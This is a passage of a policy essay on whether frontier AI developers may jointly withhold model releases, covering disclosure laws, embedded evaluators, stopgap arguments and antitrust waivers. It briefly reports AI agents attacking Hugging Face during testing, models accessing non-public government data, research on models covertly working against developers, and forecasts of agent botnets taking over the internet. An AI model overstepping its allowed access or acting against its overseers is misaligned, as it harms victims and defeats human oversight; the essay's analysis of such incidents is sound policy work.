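New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers large frontier developers. It requires similar safety frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI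 Office.

A consortium could obey both states' laws and disclose nothing in the table above except its members' own thresholds. California requires the public report when a developer releases a model, so a developer doesn't have to publish one for a model it keeps entirely to itself. The state may receive a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, but the hospital won't see it. Neither state's law requires developers to publish an agreement with competitors, their votes or the names of refused applicants.

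Voluntary disclosure by developers has also fallen. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their training data, computing power, the effects of their models and similar matters. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers also changed their questions and the group of companies, so part of the fall may not reflect a change in behaviour. The range of scores is more informative, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. IBM's score suggests that a company can be highly transparent despite commercial pressure, though IBM is not competing to build the most capable model.

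An incident in Australia shows how late a disclosure can come without clearly breaking a deadline. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The incident involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the company's admission as part of a wave of disclosures that followed news of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI announced on 21 July. Even if the access happened on 30 June, at least three weeks passed before the admission. A government that learns of an intrusion weeks later has lost the best time to secure its systems and warn the people whose records they hold.

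OpenAI may have been slow to discover the access rather than slow to report it, since it was still reviewing its models' past activity in the autumn. California's 15-day reporting deadline would have started only at discovery. The law might not have covered the incident, because most of its categories of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophic risk. Any report would have gone to an office in California. A consortium should therefore promise to search its members' records regularly and to tell the victim directly, in any country, within days of finding an incident.

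### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. By early December, Anthropic had come much closer than OpenAI to keeping that promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August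 risk report, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR is assessing misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

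The outside evaluators are capable and their work is useful, but OpenAI's employees have much wider access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged giving METR a narrower task than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the acknowledgement comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

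According to thezvi, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what a release pact would most need them to do. Transluce may come closer to doing this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to do a further assessment that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for its part of the work but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR is using its own funds. US law doesn't require either company to keep its evaluators, so each can in practice dismiss them. OpenAI can also let a short contract run out.

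Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for evaluation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* is therefore wrong to say that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Accenture's other business is a more serious problem. In December 2025 it formed a group to sell services built on Anthropic's models and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use them. Accenture therefore appears not to meet the standard set by more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who have said that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates.

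The case against METR is weaker. The American Conservative says that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The marriage and the job are public record, but the article identifies no grant, so the funding claim is unconfirmed. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR has accepted free computing credits from companies in the past.

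METR's published work also counts in its favour. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. So METR can criticise the company and get a document changed, but it cannot hold back a model.

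### Whether bank supervisors are a fair comparison

Amodei defended embedded evaluators by comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are on site only because the government requires them. Karpf expects voluntary monitors either to take better-paid jobs at the company or to be outmatched by it, and thinks the arrangement looks more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

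The comparison fails on the points that matter most. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, work inside the largest American national banks. The banks pay for this through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose or dismiss their examiners, or stop paying because they dislike the findings. The agency can order a bank to end an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives. METR has none of these powers over Anthropic. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

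Karpf goes too far when he says such monitoring doesn't work without the force of government. Invited outsiders have found real weaknesses, including several in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. Monitoring can also fail when it has state power behind it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it and had not made it fix them in time. But those supervisors could have forced the bank to act, and their superiors had to explain publicly why they hadn't.

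The disagreement has since narrowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei listed embedded evaluators as one of five elements of the legislation he wants. If Congress agreed, it would still have to decide who appoints the evaluators, and Karpf would presumably not want the companies to write that part of the law.

Even with legal backing, embedded evaluators would protect only some of the people a release pact affects. Their task is to find dangers in models and in how companies build them. Nobody has asked METR, for example, to count the hospitals that needed a model and could not get it. A consortium that relied on these evaluators alone would therefore receive expert criticism for releasing too much but almost none for withholding too much.

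### A trust and an oversight board

Two private checks already go further than evaluation, because they can impose something on the company that created them.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who hold a special class of shares but have no financial stake in the company. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the founders in 2023 as giving up control of their board to a team of experts. Under the design Anthropic published that year, the trustees would choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They could therefore replace directors who ignored the public interest, which METR cannot do.

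The trustees have no public mandate, however. Anthropic selected the first of them, and trustees choose their successors. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. This may be a sensible precaution against a trust that stops working, but it also lets those shareholders remove the check. Because the trust acts through Anthropic's board, it has no authority over the other companies in a pact.

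Meta's Oversight Board is closer to what the hospital needs, because outsiders can bring it complaints about how Meta treats their posts. Meta pays for the Board through a trust, so that the company cannot cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. Meta has promised to obey the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the Board's wider recommendations but does not have to follow them.

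In 2023 users sent the Board almost 400,000 appeals, and it issued a little over 50 decisions. It overturned Meta's original decision in most of those cases. That is good evidence of its independence, but a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong, because the Board picks unusually difficult or important cases. Although the Board could restore individual posts, Meta could still change the rules for everyone without consulting it first, as it did in January 2025 when it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech.

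A consortium could set up a board like Meta's Oversight Board to hear refused applicants, who would be far fewer than Meta's users. The board would need the power to overturn the criteria as well as single refusals, since otherwise the companies could admit one hospital and keep the rule that excluded the rest. It would also have to work quickly. Meta's board allows up to 90 days for an ordinary case, and by then a competitor might be selling a comparable model, or an attacker might have the refused hospital's records. But Meta's board can decide urgent cases within 30 days, and sometimes within 48 hours.

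## Acting until governments can: the case for a stopgap

The stopgap argument is that companies may decide jointly which frontier models to release, even though nobody authorised them to, because the danger is near and governments cannot yet act.

Courts have long accepted pleas of this kind, within limits. In November 1905 a storm hit Duluth, Minnesota, while a steamship lay at another company's dock. The crew kept the ship there, replacing the ropes as they wore out, and the waves drove it against the dock. In 1910 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the crew had acted sensibly but that the ship's owner must pay $500 for the damage. The emergency excused the crew for using the dock without permission only while the storm lasted. If the four companies withhold their models from the hospital on similar grounds, they should be able to say when the emergency will end and what they will do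 for the hospital.

Amodei made the argument in September. The Indian Express quotes him as writing that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", so companies should set standards together while legislators work. Altman's reported remark that the companies could not rely on Washington to lead a standards body points the same way. The argument has four premises:

1. The danger is serious and near.
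2. Governments cannot act in time.
3. Joint action by the companies would reduce the danger.
4. The arrangement will give way to public rules.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

### How near the danger is, and where it starts

In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

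The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that agents can pursue targets nobody gave them. It is weaker evidence about when they will be able to do damage on that scale, and outsiders have little to check the forecast against. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa su próximo modelo* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed over a year, mainly because the company used its own AI. But Anthropic had withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

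Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it down. A slowdown that applies to everyone tends to favor whoever is ahead. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to have the evidence checked.

This forecast has a more basic problem as an argument for a release pact. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests, so a promise not to release the model would not have prevented the attack. Fear of escaping agents is a reason to limit how companies train and test models, while limits on release are meant to stop criminals from buying access to a model or downloading it. To justify a release pact, the four companies would have to show that criminals are about to gain a serious new ability, which an accident during testing doesn't show.

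### A government that has not acted and one that has refused

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who cannot consent, but not on one who is awake and has refused. Companies that restrict a model's release before a government has considered the danger are in roughly the same position as a surgeon with an unconscious patient. If the government has already considered that restriction and rejected it, the companies are overruling the government.

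Governments can sometimes act within Amodei's six to twelve months. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months after Enron went bankrupt, though only after investors had lost their money. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei complained in June that legislation "moves very slowly", which is a fairer description of Congress when there is no scandal. The European Commission can already order a dangerous general-purpose model off the European market, so the companies would have more trouble justifying a stopgap in Europe than in the United States.

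In September 2026 the US government seemed to have refused guardrails on AI rather than been unable to impose them. Business Today reports that Trump criticised the idea of guardrails and attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts to slow down in several social media posts. A consortium formed that week could not have claimed to be standing in for an absent president. But Congress had not voted on the matter, and Trump signed the White House Accord before the month ended, so although he had rejected a slowdown, he had not rejected every safety measure.

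When a government declines to restrict releases, each company is still free to withhold its own models. But companies that make a pact to withhold models take away a choice of suppliers that the government had decided to leave to customers.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll combined two issues, and someone angry about a data centre may have no view on who should release a model. Still, by late November it was hard to argue that Washington had decided against regulation. A bipartisan House caucus on AI safety had formed with more than two dozen members, and several groups were urging the incoming majority to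 act.

The new Congress meets in January, but Trump can veto its bills. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They would also need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. States may well act first, since Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments.

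Members of Congress and the industry have put forward very different proposals:

| Proposal | What it would do | What it would leave to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reworked FRONTIER Act | Expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models | Whether to release a model, going by the changes reported so far |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban AI that surpasses human intellect, and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist | Decisions about less advanced models |
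| Industry draft, October 2026 | Override certain state laws, and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm is imminent | Most release decisions |

The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly the position can change. In June its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, published a draft AI framework that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the Act to override only state laws weaker than itself, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, so she may have to reintroduce the Act.

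A company could therefore say truthfully in early December that Congress was unlikely to act for some weeks. It would have to reassess that in January and whenever a bill came to a vote. Even the reworked Act might leave release decisions with the companies, so if it passed, they would have to check its provisions on releases before concluding that the government had taken over those decisions or declined to.

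The companies may also share the blame for the delay. In June Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had concentrated on modest measures, such as transparency laws and export controls, because policymakers would not accept more. That judgement may have been realistic, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, claims that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is the weak industry draft of October (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*). If a company has helped to prevent a strong law, the lack of one gives it little justification for acting in the government's place.

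### What joint action adds

The case for acting together is that developers who decide separately can end up worse off than if they had all waited. Suppose two developers would each gain 3 if both delayed a dangerous model and 1 if both released it. If only one releases, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each gains more by releasing, so both release and get 1, when a binding promise to delay would have given each of them 3.

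Lawfare quotes Amanda Askell and her co-authors describing the race on safety as a collective action problem of this kind. It adds that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all laboratories to pause, shows how little appeals do to solve the problem. OpenAI provided a more recent example in September, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

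Yet OpenAI did pause. Anthropic has also put off the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Companies can evidently delay a release by a few weeks on their own, at least when an incident has frightened them or their staff. The case for a pact is stronger when the delay must be longer.

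A longer delay, however, gives outsiders time to catch up. Diario TI reports that Amodei thinks US developers are sometimes six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a pact among US companies could keep a capability from criminals for perhaps that long, or for less time if another American developer stayed out. If the delay lasted longer, the hospital would still lack the model while its attackers had an equivalent.

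Some joint action involves no refusal. Felstead argues that developers could reduce catastrophic risk by testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources. The four companies would have to show that these steps were not enough before they could justify turning the hospital away.

### Whether private rules delay public ones

Political scientists and economists have studied this for pollution, where companies often adopt voluntary programmes while legislators consider a law.

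In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) ran experiments to test how three groups that press for environmental rules, namely voters, activists and government officials, responded when companies restrained themselves voluntarily. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

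That last result is awkward for a developer consortium. A release pact needs every capable developer to join, since any that stays out can supply a model the others withhold, but full membership also reduces the demand for a law the most. The experiments measured what people said they wanted, which is quite different from what a legislature does, and people may be harder to reassure about AI than about pollution. Still, officials and activists responded the same way as voters, even though they follow the subject for a living.

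An economic model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, explains why companies might want this result and why the public might not always lose by it. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so firms can discourage a campaign by offering just enough voluntary improvement to make it not worth the trouble.

Suppose a law would be worth 15 to the public and a campaign to pass it would cost 10, for a net gain of 5. If the firms do nothing, people will campaign. If the firms voluntarily provide an improvement worth 6, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign costs, so nobody campaigns. Both sides are better off, because the public ends up with 6 instead of 5 and the firms avoid a stricter law, but the public gets less than half the protection the law would have provided.

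Suppose an election has just filled Congress with members who want to regulate AI, and the burden of campaigning falls to 4. The law would then bring a net gain of 11, so a voluntary scheme worth 6 would leave the public worse off if it persuaded people to stop campaigning. The example also assumes that the firms keep their promise. If they quietly cut the improvement from 6 to 2 after the campaign ends, the public loses the law and most of what it got in exchange. The example also treats the public as a single group, whereas a release pact may protect most people while harming the small hospitals it excludes.

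Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also examined releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases more where the threat was greater. States with many conservationists probably differ in other ways too, so the threat may not fully explain the larger cuts.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment, and plants with a bad record were the least reliable. So the threat of law does seem to make self-regulation work better,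 but mainly when a regulator keeps monitoring, since an ultimatum can produce promises that plants don't intend to keep. This fits the experience of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which operated alongside a public regulator from the start.

Together, the studies suggest that a stopgap could weaken the pressure on its members to keep their commitments. The better the pact looks, the fewer people will press for a law, and the less its members need to fear if they relax their efforts. This hasn't obviously happened in the United States. Six companies signed the Accord in September, and two months later Trahan was tightening her bill. But the Accord is a weak promise, and an election came between the two events.

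### Whether the companies want to be replaced

The best evidence that a company expects to hand over power is that it asks for a law to take that power away. In June Anthropic (2026) published a framework of proposed legal duties for frontier developers, including testing for catastrophic risks. Amodei's outline of 30 November is more ambitious. Its audits, embedded evaluators and power to block models would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model, began using one internally or released one. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Except for safety work, a new model could not help build the next one for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that wait. An agency would also set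 capability thresholds, for which Amodei proposed no figures, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless safety had improved to match.

Amodei also wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Companies that obeyed it would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. A consortium would have little left to decide about dangerous releases under such a law. Meanwhile, Anthropic is trying its own 14-day waiting period, which Amodei admits is much shorter than the one he wants Congress to impose.

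Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, supports most of the outline, especially the parts on state laws and liability. He quotes Amodei's remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and thinks it settles the matter. But he has doubts about enforcement. He asks who would audit the risk reports and judge whether they were good enough, and he doesn't see how to write a requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't satisfy on paper while ignoring its purpose. He thinks Anthropic already has one safety framework written to comply with California's law and another that it actually follows. Large developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests adds little unless somebody can act on a bad result.

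Bullock agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but questions whether they are sincere. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, though he says he would be glad to be wrong. He suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. The reworked FRONTIER Act is already a partial test, because its treatment of state laws is close to what Amodei asked for.

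OpenAI's position is less clear. Its June blueprint asked for a federal framework with a stronger government testing centre. Its 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes shared safety standards but, as Diario TI notes, gives government no specific role. In a post about the essay, Altman said "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become (Mint's *People must remain in control of future*). He is right, but developers who agreed on standards among themselves would decide part of that question before society did.

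A stopgap that ends when government is "ready" could last for years, even if the companies running it sincerely want a successor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the duties listed in OpenAI's blueprint form a sequence, in which important requirements depend on steps the blueprint doesn't state. For example, a government could pass a law in March and have nobody able to test a model until the autumn.

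### What the critics would do instead

Some critics of the companies still support safety talks between them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their position separates these talks from agreements to restrict sales, which the stopgap argument tends to conflate. Developers may need to discuss dangers before there is a law, but it doesn't follow that they need permission to restrict what they sell.

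Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar prefer a ban. Their bill would suit someone who is certain that the danger is extreme, and it has the advantage of leaving the decision to elected legislators. But it can't stop the release of a model that is ready before Congress passes it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that anyone can reliably judge dangerous models one at a time. Common Dreams quotes their warning that Amodei's proposed law could lead to companies continuing dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a private pact would be worse, because its members would approve their own models, while the law would rely on government testers.

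Today, a company can also both hold back its own model for as long as possible and publicly ask for a law that binds everyone. This requires no authority over anyone else. It fails if a rival releases a similar model, and that is the case in which a short joint pact is easiest to defend.

### Terms that would make a stopgap temporary

Temporary measures often last longer than planned. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 as a ten-year measure, to last until private insurers had enough experience to cover nuclear accidents. In 2024 it extended the Act to 2065. Each extension may have been reasonable, and companies in a release pact would very likely find reasonable grounds to extend it too.

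The pact should therefore cover as little as possible. The four companies could agree to withhold only models that write working attacks for more than 50 of the 100 programs in a shared test, and only from customers whose identity they have not checked. They should not agree on prices or any other product. Like the shipowner in Duluth, they should also compensate those who bear the loss. For example, they could use the withheld model to search the hospital's software for security flaws, free of charge, and report what they find to the hospital and the firm that wrote the software.

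A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. If the companies began on 15 December 2026 and gave themselves 90 days, the pact would expire on 15 March 2027, about ten weeks after the new Congress meets. The members should not be able to renew it by their own vote, because they would then control when it ends. An official, or a panel the members did not appoint, would have to approve the renewal before the deadline, or the pact would lapse. It should end early if a comparable model becomes freely available or if a legislature votes down the same restriction. Each company could still withhold its own model after the pact ends.

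The companies should keep a public record of what they asked governments to do, when, and what reply they got. Without it, nobody can later tell whether officials were unable to act, had refused or had never been asked. The record should also include each dated forecast of the danger. If the companies predict an attack within six months and seek a renewal in the seventh, the official who must approve it should see the old forecast beside the new one.

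The companies should name their successor at the start, along with the powers it needs, and give it their test results as they go. If the successor is a federal agency that cannot yet test models, the companies' authority still ends on the set date. Otherwise a consortium could prolong its own power by naming a body that will never be ready.

The hardest promise to write is one not to lobby against the law that would replace the pact. Companies have a constitutional right to lobby in the United States, and legislators need to hear from engineers when a draft makes no technical sense. But the members could promise not to oppose giving government the power to decide releases, and not to pay a trade association to oppose it for them. They could also promise to publish every amendment they send to a legislator, so that Bullock could compare the amendments with the essays.

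## Giving a private body a public mandate and public oversight

A stopgap needs a replacement, which could be a private body with a public mandate from a legislature or agency rather than a government department. Private bodies already discipline American stockbrokers and write reliability rules for the electricity grid, and public officials can reject their decisions. Without such control, a mandate would give a consortium more power and still leave the hospital with nobody to appeal to.

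### Three warnings from the US Supreme Court

American judges have long been wary of private rule over outsiders, even when a legislature approved of it.

In 1935 Congress let the producers of most of the country's soft coal, together with representatives of most miners, set wages and working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). The Court called it delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the law gave private people power over others in the same business whose interests might conflict with theirs.

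In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), dress designers had refused to supply shops that also sold cheap copies of their designs. Their guild ran its own tribunals to judge accused shops, and the Supreme Court called it "an extra-governmental agency". The Court ruled that the designers could not excuse the boycott by showing that copying was wrong.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and an industry could not escape that decision by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own field.

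The dress shops were much like the hospital, since suppliers who might have competed for their business had agreed to refuse it. The coal case suggests that passing a law is not always enough. Congress had authorised the coal producers, but the Court still objected that no disinterested party made the final decision.

These rulings are about what is lawful in the United States, and a lawful arrangement can still be illegitimate. But the judges' main reason was that a company should not have the final say over its own competitors and the customers they might have served, and that reason doesn't depend on American law.

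### Four degrees of public control

Mandates differ in how much control public officials keep after granting them:

| Form of mandate | What officials can still do | What it adds to legitimacy | What it costs in speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to cooperate | Refuse or withdraw permission | An official has examined the arrangement | Days to months, usually once | Agreements under the US Defense Production Act |
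| Official recognition | Withdraw recognition from the body or its rules | An official has checked who decides, or by what rules | Months at the start, little afterwards | The EU's code of practice for AI |
| Approval of each rule | Reject a rule or send it back | An official shares responsibility for every rule | Months for each rule | Electricity reliability standards |
| Power to overrule a decision | Reverse what the body did in a particular case | The losing side can get a public ruling | Little if review comes afterwards | Discipline of stockbrokers |

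Suppose the four companies agree to withhold any model that scores above 50 on their shared hacking test. If officials have only permitted the pact, the hospital knows just that they did not object to it. If officials have recognized the pact, the hospital knows that they found the companies' procedure acceptable. If an agency must approve each rule, a public official has accepted the limit of 50 and can explain why. The hospital could get the model only if officials had the power to overrule the companies' decisions and the law let refused customers appeal.

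A single mandate can combine several of these. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the rules for brokers and can reverse the penalties.

### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Competitors in the United States have several ways to seek permission to cooperate. Congress can exempt them from antitrust law. The Justice Department can tell them in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, or it can publish general guidance with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that guidance controls only the agencies' own enforcement decisions, although courts may find it persuasive. Customers could therefore still sue.

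Officials can grant permission quickly when they want to. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days. The following month the Justice Department cleared five medical distributors to work with the government on supplying protective equipment.

In his September essay, Amodei said the government should mediate, or at least enable, safety discussions between the companies. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he thought officials need not take part but would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations. He was therefore willing to accept the government's permission without its supervision, which is the weakest kind of mandate.

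OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Both men may have been right, because they had different conversations in mind. Existing law probably lets companies warn one another about a software flaw, but an agreement on pace or release dates is much riskier legally.

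The requests seem to have grown. By 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made that charge, saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that established companies might use rules to keep challengers out. He was giving his personal opinion and said President Trump would set the administration's policy. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any leading developer with a specific concern.

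Some smaller developers were hostile. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, but it is also an outsider that such rules might bind.

### What the Buist lawsuit adds

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down alone and object only to companies agreeing to do so together, arguing that competitors may not "decide among themselves that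 competition is too dangerous".

The plaintiffs rely on public statements instead of leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies on the same day as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' argument that the companies showed they understood the antitrust risk by asking for a waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law, which the plaintiffs argue showed that the companies intended to go ahead anyway.

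This is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. A careful company might ask for permission because it doesn't know whether it needs any, and the rivals' general support did not commit them to any limit. The request is stronger evidence about authority, because a company that asks the government for a waiver has accepted that it cannot give itself the right to act with its rivals.

By early December, no court had publicly decided whether the four companies made an agreement. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case.

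The lawsuit also represents only some of the people a slowdown affects. Subscribers complain that the products they pay for will improve more slowly than they should. People who might be harmed by a dangerous model could want the opposite result, but nobody in the case represents them. A judge who strikes down a pact rules that the companies may not act together, but does not decide how cautious each company should be.

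In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether coordinated rollouts of AI need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but saw some value in agency guidance. The Chamber chose the experts, so their majority view is weak evidence, but some of their reasons are useful.

One contributor argued that antitrust agencies should not weigh lost competition against gains in safety, because they have neither the remit nor the expertise. If so, even a business review letter gives a release pact little authority. Justice Department lawyers can judge whether a pact suppresses competition, but they have no mandate to decide how much danger a hospital should bear. Another contributor preferred to regulate AI in advance. Felstead similarly argues that a coordinated pause would largely avoid the antitrust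 problem if a law required developers to stop at set thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Legislators would then make the decision that a waiver leaves to the companies.

### Supervised agreements under section 708

Congress has already created a form of permission with much more supervision than Amodei asked for. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Cold War, protects agreements that competitors make at the government's invitation to help with national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. An agreement goes through these steps:

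1. **Sponsor.** The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The official who sponsors the agreement needs the attorney general's approval before consulting the companies.
2. **Notice.** The sponsor announces the meetings at which the companies will develop the agreement, at least seven days ahead. Interested people can attend or send their views, unless officials have grounds to close the meeting.
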